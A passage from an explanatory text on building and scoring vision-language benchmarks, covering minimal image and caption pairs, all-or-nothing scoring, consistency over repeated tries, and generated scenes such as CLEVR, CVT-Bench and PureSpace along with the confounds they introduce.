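*Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to yes-or-no questions about clipart scenes. In the original dataset, always answering "yes" was right 68% of the time, and a neural network given only the questions was right more than 78% of the time. To pair each question with both a "yes" scene and a "no" scene, rather than just balance the answers overall, Zhang and colleagues asked crowd workers to change each scene as little as possible until the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. On the balanced dataset, a model given only the questions did no better than chance.

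About a fifth of the balanced test items have no partner with the opposite answer. Workers could not flip the answer for about 6% of the test scenes because the clipart library lacked the necessary pieces, such as rain. For another 15%, the most common answer among ten people was not the one the worker had intended.

Editing photographs in this way was impractical at the time, so Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, looked for a second photograph for each question in VQA. They called the result VQA v2. For each question, a worker saw the 24 photographs most similar to the original and picked one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, such as "What color is the banana?", which needs a banana that isn't yellow. Ten other people then answered the question about each new photograph.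 For about 9% of the questions, the answer turned out to be the same for both photographs.

Goyal and colleagues trained HieCoAtt, a leading model of the time, on the original VQA. It scored 57.1% on the original questions and 50.3% on the balanced ones, but it answered correctly for both photographs in only 13.5% of pairs. In 59.9% of pairs it gave the same answer for both. After training on balanced data, it was right on both photographs in 17.7% of pairs and gave the same answer for both in 49.4%.

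Some of this improvement may come from extra data, since the full balanced training set is about twice the size of the original. HieCoAtt's accuracy on single questions rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with a balanced set of the original size, and to 54.6% with the full set.

Single-question accuracy on VQA v2 is still a poor guide to whether a model uses the image. A model that saw only the questions scored 67.0% on the yes-or-no questions, although it could score only 50% if every question were paired with one "yes" image and one "no" image. The excess presumably comes from unpaired questions and questions whose answers people disagreed on. The paired photographs also differ in many ways besides the fact being tested, because the workers who paired them could choose only from existing pictures.

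### Scoring two captions against two images

A pair can also vary the text. Each set in Winoground, a 2022 benchmark, has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) gives the example of "a red tin next to a blue bottle" and "a blue tin next to a red bottle". A model can't tell these captions apart just by detecting which objects and colours are present. It also has to work out which colour belongs to which object, an ability that researchers call compositionality.

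Many of the models tested on such benchmarks are dual encoders, including CLIP, the model inside the atemporal probe. A dual encoder is a type of VLM that turns an image and a caption into separate lists of numbers and measures how similar they are, instead of writing an answer. Dual encoders are useful for image search because an operator can process millions of pictures once and then compare each new query with the stored results.

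Two captions and two images give four similarities.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption 1 | *a* | *b* |
| Caption 2 | *c* | *d* |

The correct matches are *a* and *d*. Winoground has three scores, each of which is the share of sets that meet a condition:

- The text score requires each image to be more similar to its own caption than to the other caption: *a* > *c* and *d* > *b*.
- The image score requires each caption to be more similar to its own image than to the other image: *a* > *b* and *d* > *c*.
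- The group score requires all four inequalities, which means that *a* and *d* are both larger than *b* and *c*.

Suppose *a* = 0.31, *b* = 0.33, *c* = 0.27 and *d* = 0.34. Each image is closer to its own caption than to the other caption, so the set passes the text test. But caption 1 is closer to image 2 than to image 1, so the set fails the image test and therefore the group test.

If the four similarities were random, all 24 ways of ranking them would be equally likely. The group test requires *a* and *d* to take the top two places. Each pair, *a* and *d* or *b* and *c*, can appear in either order, so 2 × 2 = 4 of the 24 rankings pass. The chance level is 1 in 6 (16.7%).

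The text and image scores each have a chance level of 1 in 4, because each depends on two comparisons between separate pairs of similarities. The group score's chance level is higher than the product of these two chances, 1 in 16, because both tests use the same four similarities, so a set that passes one is more likely to pass the other.

A model can score far below 1 in 6 without systematically matching captions to the wrong images. Suppose the model scores caption 1 as more similar than caption 2 to almost any picture, perhaps because caption 1 describes a more common scene. Then *a* > *c*, but also *b* > *d*, so the model fails the set. Delisle and Perona found this kind of bias on What's Up, a benchmark of spatial words. One version of CLIP chose the right caption 92.2% of the time when the correct word was "on" and 22.3% when it was "under".

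### One edit at a time in CompoSET

The images in a Winoground pair are not closely matched, although the captions are. Language experts searched the Getty Images library for a picture to fit each caption separately, so the two pictures may differ in setting, layout and style. These differences are a confound because a model might match a caption to the right picture from the general look of the scene, or fail for a reason unrelated to word order. Delisle and Perona calculated that about 97% of pixels differ between paired images in Winoground and four other benchmarks that pair different scenes. Some earlier benchmarks have much closer pairs. In What's Up, only 11% of pixels differ, but the scenes contain only two objects.

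They built CompoSET to combine close pairs with crowded, natural-looking scenes:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes a description of a scene with many objects, and an image generator draws it.
2. Claude proposes single changes to the scene. There are 16 types, such as changing an object's colour, removing an object, swapping the positions of two objects or closing something that was open.
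3. The image generator makes each change to the original image, with instructions to leave everything else alone.
4. Claude writes a caption for each image at three lengths. The two captions differ only in the phrase about the change, as in "a red metal tin" and "a blue metal tin".
5. One of the researchers checks that the object count is right, that nothing unrelated has appeared, vanished or moved, that the change matches the caption, and that the caption makes clear which object it means.

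The reviewer discarded 511 of 2,287 attempts (22.4%), most often those that removed an object. The remaining 1,776 pairs come from 80 scenes. On average, 8% of the pixels differ within a pair, though changes to a person's pose or action alter 21% to 31%. Delisle and Perona also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for unintended changes in 300 pairs. They checked each one it flagged and confirmed such changes in 0.67% of the pairs. The true share could be higher, since nobody checked the pairs that Gemini did not flag.

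Each scene has about 22 edits, so a designer can compare different changes to the same scene. With only one edit per scene, the designer could not tell whether a model failed because the scene was cluttered or because the change was hard to detect. Delisle and Perona found that 17 of the 80 scenes were among the hardest quarter for most models, but 94.7% of the variation in success was between edits of the same scene.

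The repeated scenes also show that one shortcut remains. When a tin changes from red to blue, a model can often match the caption by detecting blue, without working out which object is blue. When two objects swap colours, both colours appear in both images, so detecting one colour no longer works. The 22 dual encoders tested had group scores between 17.2% and 52.4% on colour changes, but 21 of them scored 5.8% or less on colour swaps. Delisle and Perona infer that the models systematically favour the wrong assignment of colours. A general bias towards one of the captions would also explain these scores, but either way most of the models can't reliably tell which object has which colour.

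Across all edits, all 22 models scored at or below chance. The best, SigLIP-2, scored 13.9%, where chance was 16.7%. It had scored 49.5% on BiVLC, a benchmark that pairs images of different scenes. Delisle and Perona conclude that much of the apparent progress of dual encoders comes from flaws in earlier benchmarks.

CompoSET shows that these models miss small changes, but it is weaker evidence about why they did well on other benchmarks. Its scenes contain about 21 objects on average, against six in BiVLC, so the changed object is probably smaller and harder to find. The dual encoders also scored at or below chance on Winoground, where SigLIP-2 reached 15.2%, so separately sourced images don't always inflate scores. A more direct test would keep CompoSET's captions but create the second image from scratch. If scores rose, differences between the whole scenes would probably be the reason.

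Delisle and Perona also tested three VLMs that generate answers, which the result for the 22 dual encoders does not cover. They gave these models 200 pairs and asked them to choose between two captions or two images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a group score of 42.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 12.0%. These scores aren't comparable with those of the dual encoders, for which the chance level is 1 in 6. A model guessing at random in this test would get all four choices right only 1 time in 16. The order of the options also affected the scores. Gemini scored 76.5% at choosing an image when the right one came first and 30.0% when it came second, so the researchers asked every question in both orders and averaged the results.

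### Traces of editing

An edited image may contain traces of the editing, such as smoother textures. A model that detects them could score well on pairs without detecting the edited fact. In a dataset where 68% of the original scenes have the answer "yes", the edited partners of those scenes should have the answer "no". The model could then get 68% of the pairs right without using the question, by answering "yes" to every original scene and "no" to every edited one.

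Editing traces are harder to exploit in CompoSET, because they don't reveal which caption fits the edited image. They would help only if the edited captions also had a recognisable feature, such as describing less typical objects. A model trained on similar material could learn to connect the two clues, as with the pairs of code words that Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber planted in SNLI. The scores of the 22 dual encoders show no sign that they used such a connection, but a high score from a model trained on similar edits would need closer examination.

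A designer can make editing traces less informative by editing both images in each pair, with one edit changing something irrelevant to the question. For yes-or-no questions, the designer can also start from "yes" scenes as often as from "no" scenes. To check for remaining traces, the designer can train a classifier to separate edited images from originals without seeing the text. Such traces can be so obvious that a classifier in *From Knowing to Abstaining* identified every unanswerable question from masked pictures.

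### Four scores from one set of answers

Filming both versions of an event avoids traces of editing. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 pairs of short videos that show the same people, objects and background but differ in how something happens over time. The researchers had people film 57.7% of the videos, took 24.0% from the internet and made 18.3% in simulation. They kept a pair only if two annotators, working independently, both approved every combination of video and question.

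Each pair of videos comes with two questions. In one pair, a girl walking through a park gradually speeds up in the first video and slows down in the second. The questions are "Does the girl gradually speed up?" and "Does the girl gradually slow down?" Each question has opposite answers for the two videos, so a complete set has four answers. Li and colleagues score them in four ways:

- Accuracy is the share of single answers that are right.
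- Question accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly for both videos.
- Video accuracy is the share of videos for which the model answers both questions correctly.
- Instance accuracy is the share of sets in which all four answers are right.

The table gives these scores for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and for people.

| | Accuracy (%) | Question accuracy (%) | Video accuracy (%) | Instance accuracy (%) |
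|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5, no video | 47.3 | 9.4 | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, one random frame | 52.2 | 14.8 | 32.3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5, shuffled frames | 49.6 | 10.7 | 23.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5, full video | 77.3 | 58.5 | 67.2 | 46.3 |
| People | 99.3 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 98.2 |

With a single frame, GPT-5 answered 52.2% of the questions correctly but only 4.5% of the complete sets. Both results are close to chance, so single frames revealed little about the answers. Chance for a complete set is 1 in 16 (6.3%) because a guessing model makes four independent choices.

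The two middle scores help show how a model fails. Suppose a model ignores the video and always says that the girl speeds up and does not slow down. It gets both questions right for the first video and both wrong for the second, so its video accuracy is 50%. Its question accuracy is 0%, because it never changes an answer between videos. A model that says "yes" to everything scores 0% on both. GPT-5's single-frame scores, 14.8% for questions and 32.3% for videos, are closer to the first pattern, which suggests that it often gave answers that agreed with each other but did not depend on the video.

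In the no-video test, GPT-5 received identical text for both videos, so it could get a question right for both only by changing its answer. It did this for 9.4% of the questions. Its overall accuracy implies that it was wrong for both videos on another 14.8%. GPT-5 gave different answers to identical text for between 9% and 24% of the questions, depending on how many of its wrong answers were refusals. As in the blind runs of *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, some of its correct answers were luck.

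As on LVBench, the full-video scores depend on how many frames the model receives. Going from one frame per second to five raised instance accuracy from 46.3% to 51.0% for GPT-5 and from 48.2% to 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the study. At ten frames per second, both models' accuracy fell back to about 50%.

### Random slips and repeated tries

All-or-nothing scoring also penalizes random slips. A model that has the skill but gets 5% of its answers wrong at random would get all four answers right in about 81% (0.95⁴) of TimeBlind's sets.

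Two extreme cases help estimate how much this matters for GPT-5, which has an accuracy of 77.3%. If its errors were all independent slips at the same rate, its instance accuracy would be 0.773⁴, or 36%. If it instead had the skill for some sets and ignored the video on the rest, getting half of those answers right, it would need the skill for about 55% of sets to reach 77.3%, and its instance accuracy would also be about 55%. Its actual instance accuracy is 46.3%, roughly midway between the two, so slips may explain some of its failures but are unlikely to explain them all.

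The material itself causes few errors when people answer the questions. All four answers were correct in 98.2% of the sets, even though each answer in a set came from a different annotator, who saw one video and one question at a time.

Evidence from text benchmarks supports the concern about slips. *Measured or Real?*, a 2026 paper, tested 15 models on 2,365 school science questions, using 32 prompt set-ups that varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. It estimated how reliably a single set-up measures which questions are hard for a given model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability was at most 0.65 for every model, but averaging over all 32 set-ups raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that scored above chance. Which pairs a model fails may similarly depend on the prompt, although the study did not test pairs or images.

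The simplest remedy is to ask each question several times. A model that always gives both questions in a pair the same answer never gets the pair right, while a model that makes random mistakes gets it right on most tries. Repetition can therefore distinguish the last two models in the table at the start of this section.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency over both repeated tries and close variants of a question. The benchmark has 544 simple prompts in 136 families of four, and more than half include an image. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The strictest score counts a family only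 if the model answers all four prompts correctly on every try.

The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues allowed several tries and counted the best results, all five passed every family. Under the strict score, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. These models could solve every type of problem in the benchmark, but not consistently.

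Their errors were concentrated in certain families. Even with only two tries per variant, a family requires eight correct answers. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass 0.97⁸, or 78%, of the families, and fewer with more tries. The actual average is higher. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudging a position, direction or path in an image made up 31% and miscounting objects 23%.

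Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if the failure seemed absurd for such a capable model. This selection makes sense for finding weaknesses, but it makes inconsistent answers more common than they would be in a random sample of easy questions.

Humanity's First Exam claims to measure reliability, so it should count random slips. CompoSET and TimeBlind claim to measure whether a model can detect a particular difference, so slips add noise to their results. The question families in Humanity's First Exam also can't replace minimal pairs, because a change in wording or layout need not change the answer, and a model could pass several variants by giving the same answer each time. To measure both skill and reliability, a designer can run each minimal pair several times and report how often the model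 gets both questions right. Pairs it never gets right suggest a missing skill or a faulty item, while pairs it gets right only sometimes suggest slips or guessing.

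## Generated scenes and programmed questions

Editing a photograph lets a designer control one fact about a scene, while generating the whole scene with a program lets the designer set every fact, from the number of objects to the camera angle. The designer can then compute the correct answer to any question about those facts. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) used this approach in *CLEVR* to make 100,000 pictures of simple solids and about a million questions. They named the benchmark partly after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him.

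### How CLEVR makes an item

The generator works in five steps:

1. It samples three to ten objects. Each has a random shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), size (small or large), material (shiny metal or matte rubber), colour (one of eight) and position on the ground.
2. It rejects ambiguous layouts, in which objects intersect, one object is completely hidden, or two objects are so nearly aligned in the picture that "left" or "behind" would be unclear.
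3. It renders the scene with Blender, a 3D graphics program, and shifts the camera and lights slightly at random.
4. It stores the scene as a graph. Each node is an object with its attributes, and the links between nodes record which objects are left of, right of, in front of or behind which others.
5. It fills in a question template and runs the question on the graph to find the answer.

The fifth step is possible because each question is also a small program, built from operations such as filter (keep the objects with a given attribute), relate (find the objects in a given direction from another object) and count. The following invented scene has five objects, listed from left to right.

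| Object | Description | Distance from the left edge (% of picture width) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small blue metal sphere | 15 |
| 2 | Large green rubber cylinder | 30 |
| 3 | Large grey metal cube | 45 |
| 4 | Small red rubber cube | 65 |
| 5 | Small red metal sphere | 85 |

The question "How many metal things are left of the red cube?" becomes this program:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Start with the whole scene | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
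| Filter by colour: red | 4, 5 |
| Filter by shape: cube | 4 |
| Check that exactly one object remains | 4 |
| Relate: left of object 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Filter by material: metal | 1, 3 |
| Count | 2 |

The check in the fourth row detects ill-posed questions. "What colour is the cube left of the red sphere?" has no single answer here, because objects 3 and 4 are both cubes to the left of object 5. The generator also rejects questions with a trivial shortcut, which Johnson and colleagues call degenerate. The scene has only one cylinder, so a model can answer "What colour is the cylinder left of the red cube?" while ignoring the red cube.

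A template has up to 19 blanks, and most ways of filling them produce bad questions. Trying them all would take too long, so the generator fills one blank at a time and abandons a combination as soon as the graph rules it out. In the scene above, the generator would abandon any question about something left of a purple sphere.

### Balancing the answers

CLEVR has 90 question families, each with one program template and about four ways of wording it. Within each family, the generator discards some questions so that the possible answers occur about equally often. For example, if it produced three questions answered "no" for every one answered "yes", it could discard two-thirds of the "no" questions at random.

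This worked well for questions about a single object's attributes. A network that Johnson and colleagues trained on the questions alone scored close to chance on these: about 50% on size and material, 33.3% on shape and 12.5% on colour. It scored further above chance on questions about whether an object exists (60%, where chance is 50%) and on counting (42%).

Johnson and colleagues suspect that the answers to some existence questions can be guessed from the question's length. Fewer objects match "large red cube" than "red cube", so a question with the longer description is more likely to have the answer "no". One question family can produce both descriptions, so balancing answers across the family doesn't remove this pattern. Answers to counting questions are hard to balance because a scene with at most ten objects will rarely contain eight that match a description.

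### What CLEVR showed about early models

The best model that Johnson and colleagues tested used attention, which let it give more weight to the relevant parts of the picture. It was good at finding an object and naming one of its attributes. But on questions such as "Is the cube the same size as the sphere?", every model scored about 50%, no better than chance. The attention model also did poorly at counting, scoring 52% compared with 42% for the network that saw only the questions.

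The programs let researchers test which steps a model needed. In the invented scene, "What size is the sphere left of the red cube?" passes the checks because there are two spheres and the question has to specify one. But both spheres are small, so a model can answer correctly without finding the red cube. Johnson and colleagues removed operations from each program until they had the shortest version that still gave the right answer. On questions about an object's attributes, accuracy hardly depended on the length of the original program but fell as the shortened version grew longer. Counting the steps in a question can therefore overstate how much reasoning it requires.

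Johnson and colleagues used the same method to look for a spatial shortcut. A model might interpret "left of the red cube" as "in the left half of the picture". In the invented scene, this gives the right answer to the counting question, since objects 1 and 3 are the only metal things in the left half. When they excluded the questions that this rule answers correctly, the attention model did significantly worse on questions about attributes. On existence questions, no model did better than always giving the most common answer.

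Another experiment, released as CLEVR-CoGenT, tested whether models had learned colour and shape separately. In Condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. Condition B swaps the two sets of colours. Spheres can have any of the eight colours in both conditions, so they serve as a control.

After training on Condition A, the attention model named the colours of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time in Condition A and 51% in Condition B. Its accuracy on spheres hardly changed, so it could still recognise the colours. It had presumably learned that cubes are rarely red. Like VQA-CP, this test requires control over the training data.

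CLEVR no longer separates strong models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *PURESPACE* that performance on it "has largely saturated", and *OmniSpatial* (2025) says much the same of elementary tests of spatial relations and counting. Johnson and colleagues never meant a high score to be a goal in itself, and warned that a hand-built system with knowledge of CLEVR's small world might score well on it and fail everywhere else.

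### Changing one factor

Later benchmarks use generated scenes to make one aspect of a task harder while keeping the rest the same. *MultiView-Bench* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2026) shows a model six views of a scene with the X, Y and Z axes drawn in it. The model must say whether a target object's position along each axis is positive, negative or zero relative to a central object. There are 27 possible answers, so chance accuracy is 3.7%.

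The designers vary the number of axes along which the target's position can differ from the central object's, called the degrees of freedom. With one degree of freedom, the target lies on an axis through the central object. With two, it lies in the plane of two such axes, and with three it can be anywhere. The table gives the accuracy of four models.

| | One degree (%) | Two degrees (%) | Three degrees (%) |
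|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.0 | 12.2 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.0 | 21.0 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3 | 34.0 | 56.3 |

The seven older models the designers tested averaged 31.3% with one degree of freedom and 18.6% with three, as expected if more degrees of freedom made the task harder. But the eight newer models averaged 42.9% with one and 47.1% with three. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the degrees of freedom do not form a scale of difficulty.

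One likely reason is that this factor changes more than the geometry. If the target lies on one axis, the correct answer is zero for the other two, so a model that rarely answers "zero" will do badly. The number of plausible answers also changes. If the axis or plane varies between items, there are 6 possible positions with one degree of freedom, 12 with two and 8 with three. Seven of the nine Claude and Gemini models scored lowest with two degrees, which has the most possible positions. A designer could test this explanation by scoring each axis separately and comparing accuracy on the zeros with accuracy on the other answers.

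*CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) varies the viewpoint instead. A model sees a scene from one side only and must say how two objects would be arranged for someone looking from another angle.

Suppose a cup is 2 units to the right of a plate and 1 unit behind it, written as (2, 1). Walking halfway round the table turns (*x*, *y*) into (−*x*, −*y*), so the cup is at (−2, −1), to the left and in front. Walking a quarter of the way round turns (*x*, *y*) into (*y*, −*x*), so the cup is at (1, −2), to the right and in front. A half turn reverses both directions, while a quarter turn swaps the left-right and front-behind axes and reverses one of them.

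Five models answered questions about CVT-Bench's generated scenes, one scene at a time. On average they gave exactly the right set of relations for 81.8% of the questions about half turns and 57.3% of those about quarter turns. For diagonal viewpoints, such as 45°, the figure was 45.5%. But CVT-Bench's main measure is F1, which gives partial credit. It is calculated as

F1 = 2 × correct relations given ÷ (relations given + relations in the correct answer).

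If the correct answer is "left and behind" and a model answers "left and in front", its F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 2), or 50%. By F1, diagonal viewpoints (72.0%) were easier than quarter turns (66.3%). The angle affects scores, but which angle is hardest depends on the scoring rule.

A model could also fail after a turn because it misjudged the original picture. To separate this error from errors in turning the scene, Vellamcheti and colleagues mathematically rotated each model's own answer for the original view and compared the result with its answer for the new viewpoint. A model that misread the picture but turned its mistaken scene correctly would get full credit. The answers agreed 93.6% of the time for half turns and about 65% for quarter turns, which is good evidence that the models have trouble with quarter turns themselves.

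### Combining factors

A factorial design tests every combination of viewpoint and number of objects, so the designer can tell whether one worsens the effect of the other, which varying them in separate experiments can't show. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | 4 objects (%) | 8 objects (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original view | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Quarter turn | 70 | 30 | 50 |
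| Average | 80 | 55 | |

A main effect is the average effect of one factor across all levels of the other. The main effect of the turn is a loss of 35 points (85 to 50), and that of the extra objects is a loss of 25 points (80 to 55). An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the other. The extra objects lower the score by 10 points in the original view but by 40 after a quarter turn, so the interaction is 30 points.

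A designer who hadn't tested the hardest combination, in the bottom-right cell, would probably have subtracted the two separate losses, 20 and 10 points, from the top-left score and predicted 60%. The actual score of 30% suggests that the two changes together create a difficulty that neither creates alone, such as keeping track of many objects while rotating them.

Small interactions are harder to interpret because they depend on the scale used to measure the effects. If each change multiplied the chance of success instead of subtracting from it, the prediction would be 90% × 7/9 × 8/9, or about 62%. An interaction can also appear because scores near chance can't fall much further or because scores near 100% can't rise much.

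CVT-Bench has a factorial design. It tests each model on all 120 combinations of scene source (generated or real indoor), number of scenes per prompt (one or many), input format (three) and viewpoint (ten). The table shows F1 for two of these factors, averaged across the others.

| | One scene in the prompt (%) | Several scenes in the prompt (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated scenes | 82.1 | 61.3 | 20.8 |
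| Real scenes | 73.7 | 53.9 | 19.8 |

Extra scenes lower the score by about 20 points on average, and real scenes lower it by about 8. The interaction between the two is only 1 point, so extra scenes lower the score by almost the same amount in both settings. GPT-5.2 received 10 scenes at a time and the other models received 20, but excluding GPT-5.2 gives losses from extra scenes of 25.3 and 24.4 points in the two settings and nearly the same interaction.

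CVT-Bench also compares sparse scenes (2 to 5 objects) with dense ones (6 to 10), and fully visible objects with partly hidden ones. Vellamcheti and colleagues found only modest and uneven effects. The density comparison is weaker than the viewpoint comparison because it uses different scenes, whereas the same pairs of objects appear at every angle. The designers also put the sparse scenes first and the dense ones last, so in prompts with several scenes, a dense scene nearly always appeared with other dense scenes. A drop in accuracy there could come from the scene itself or from the other scenes in the prompt. Shuffling the scenes would separate these two effects.

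Each new factor in a factorial design multiplies the number of combinations. BedBench's flat tiles changed three things at once, and separating them, with two levels each, would take eight versions of every item.

### Supplying the facts in another form

Because the generator has a complete description of each scene, the designer can also give the model some of the facts it would normally have to work out. If the score rises sharply, working out those facts was probably an obstacle.

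CVT-Bench presents each scene in three formats. The image format is a picture with labelled objects. The box format replaces the picture with a list of the objects and the coordinates of the rectangle around each one. The graph format contains the same list plus every relation between the objects in the original view. The table gives F1 for single generated scenes.

| | Image (%) | Boxes (%) | Graph (%) |
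|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.2 | 92.5 | 89.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.3 | 86.1 | 82.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 OS | 71.8 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 73.3 | 86.1 | 82.4 |

The two Qwen models gained about 13 points when coordinates replaced the picture, so part of their difficulty was probably locating the objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nothing, which suggests it already read these simple pictures well.

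The graph format contains everything in the box format and more, yet three of the five models scored about 3 to 4 points lower with it. The drop can't be due to missing information, so it might come from a longer prompt or an unfamiliar layout. Changing the format alone can lower scores by a few points, so a gap of that size between two formats is poor evidence about which skill a model lacks. The box format also loses some information, since a flat rectangle doesn't directly state how far away an object is.

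Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, replace pictures with written descriptions, many of which include distances and angles. Their benchmark, SiT-Bench, has 3,892 questions about the described scenes. Some questions come from existing visual benchmarks, and VLMs wrote the others and their descriptions from pictures. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, removed questions that the description answered outright or lacked the information to answer, and experts then reviewed the rest.

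The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59.5%, compared with 27.3% for chance. Its errors can't come from misreading a picture, but some may not come from poor spatial reasoning either, because people scored only 74.4%. A long description is hard to keep in mind, and it can be unclear or omit something. It can also make a question easier by stating a relation that someone looking at the picture would have to notice. To measure how seeing the pictures affects performance, an evaluator would need to ask the same questions with the pictures and compare the scores.

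On SiT-Bench, the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.1% and Qwen3-8B, a text-only model from the same family, scored 37.9%, although neither received any images. Guo and colleagues suggest that training on images teaches a model spatial knowledge that carries over to text. The advantage nearly disappeared when both models reasoned at length before answering (45.7% and 45.0%), so training on images may only have improved answers given without long reasoning. The two models may also have had different training on text.

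### Supplying a correct history

In a changing scene, a model has to recognise objects and remember what happened to them. Liao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) try to separate these two skills in *SpaMEM*. They generated 1,000 simulated houses where objects appear, move between pieces of furniture and disappear. The model must list the objects present, and its answer is scored using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

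| What the model receives | InternVL3 | All eight models |
|---|---|---|
| One view, with questions about the objects on one piece of furniture | 0.36 | 0.10–0.36 |
| The current view and a correct written history | 0.90 | 0.80–0.92 |
| The sequence of images without the history | 0.13 | 0.09–0.17 |

All eight are open-weight models, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial ones.

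Liao and colleagues interpret the fall from 0.90 to 0.13 as a sign that the models' apparent memory depends on text. But removing the history takes away the names of the objects as well as the record of what happened earlier. InternVL3 scored only 0.36 when it had to name objects in a single view, so it would do badly on a long sequence even with perfect memory. With the history, it may have been able to copy much of the answer from the text.

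A factorial design would include the missing combination, in which the model receives a correct list of the objects visible in each image but isn't told what changed. The model would no longer have to recognize the objects, but it would still have to remember them. A score near 0.90 would mean that recognition was the main problem, while a score near 0.13 would mean that memory was.

Another task remained hard even with the history. It asks for the sequence of containers that an object passed through, and answers are scored from 0 to 1 by how closely they match the true sequence. No model scored above 0.20 with the history, and Liao and colleagues report that all of them scored zero without it. The low scores with a correct history are better evidence of a reasoning problem than the drop on the listing task, because the designers had already supplied the facts.

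### When the help does the whole task

PureSpace, a benchmark by Li, Zhang and colleagues, shows how supplying a skill can remove more than the designer intended. Its generator builds stepped solids layer by layer. In each of three tasks, the model is given a solid and must identify either which of four pictures shows the same solid rotated, how the solid looks from above, or which piece would complete it into a cube. The solids have no familiar names or uses, so knowledge of everyday objects helps little.

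GPT-4o scored 36.3% on the easy version of the benchmark, where chance is 25%. Li and colleagues then added a separate network that works out the solid's exact shape, and a renderer that draws the shape after the rotation or other change. GPT-4o only had to choose the option that matched the drawing, and its score rose to 97.4%. They conclude that the obstacle for VLMs is seeing the shape rather than reasoning about it.

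The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because the renderer also performs the rotation. GPT-4o no longer has to perceive the solid or rotate it, so either skill could have been the obstacle. Giving the model the shape as a list of coordinates and having it do the rotation would be a fairer test.

In the hard version of the task, the wrong options are solids that differ from the correct one by a single moved corner. Even with the drawing for comparison, Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 40.7% on this version, compared with 88.2% on the easy one. Many of its errors must therefore come from failing to tell similar pictures apart, or from small mistakes in the drawing, rather than from failing to imagine a rotation.

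### Confounds that generation introduces

Details of a generated scene's rendering style can change a model's score even when they are irrelevant to the question. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the colours in MultiView-Bench, from random to pink and coral, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 34.3% to 18.3%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 85.7% to 91.3%. In a benchmark with one fixed colour scheme, the gap between these two models would therefore depend on which colours the designers chose.

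The drawn axes had an even larger effect. On a version of the task with three flat views, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 55.7% with the axes in their usual directions and 5.7% after the designers rotated them by 135°. Zhang and colleagues noticed that models often ignore the drawn directions and assume the textbook arrangement. A benchmark that always used that arrangement would reward the assumption. CLEVR's small random changes to the camera and lights guard against a similar problem, but only for the features its designers thought to vary.

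Template wording is another risk, as VSI-Bench showed. One remedy is to ask for the same fact in different words. CVT-Bench does this by asking about a 360° turn, which leads back to the original view. With one generated scene in the prompt, models gave the same answer to both versions 99.1% of the time, so wording can't explain much of their trouble with other angles. With several scenes in the prompt, agreement fell to 85.8%.

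The generator can also leave regularities in the answer options. GPT-4o scored higher on the hard version of PureSpace than on the easy one (44.5% against 36.3%), although people found the hard version slightly harder. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 19.0% on the hard version, well below the roughly 25% expected of a model that could not do the task and found no clue in the options.

How the generator makes the hard options may explain both results. Each wrong option differs from the correct solid by one moved corner, while two wrong options usually differ from each other by two moved corners, so the correct option is the one most like the rest. A model that picks the most typical picture would score above chance without using the original solid, and one that picks the odd one out would score below chance. Running the benchmark with the options but not the original solid would show whether models do either.

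A designer can prevent this shortcut by crossing two changes. The four options are then the correct solid, the solid with change A, the solid with change B and the solid with both. Each option differs from two others by one change and from the third by two, so none is more typical than the rest.

A model trained on a generator's output has many more chances to learn the patterns in that output. Li and colleagues trained small networks on thousands of PureSpace items, one network for each task. The network trained on rotation scored 96.6% on new easy rotation items but 34.1% on views from above and 22.5% on completing the cube. The network trained on views from above transferred to completing the cube, where it scored 70.3%, but scored 23.8% on rotation. The networks could not answer new scenes from the same generator by memory, but a near-perfect score on those scenes did not indicate a general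 ability to reason about shapes.

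## Adding distractors

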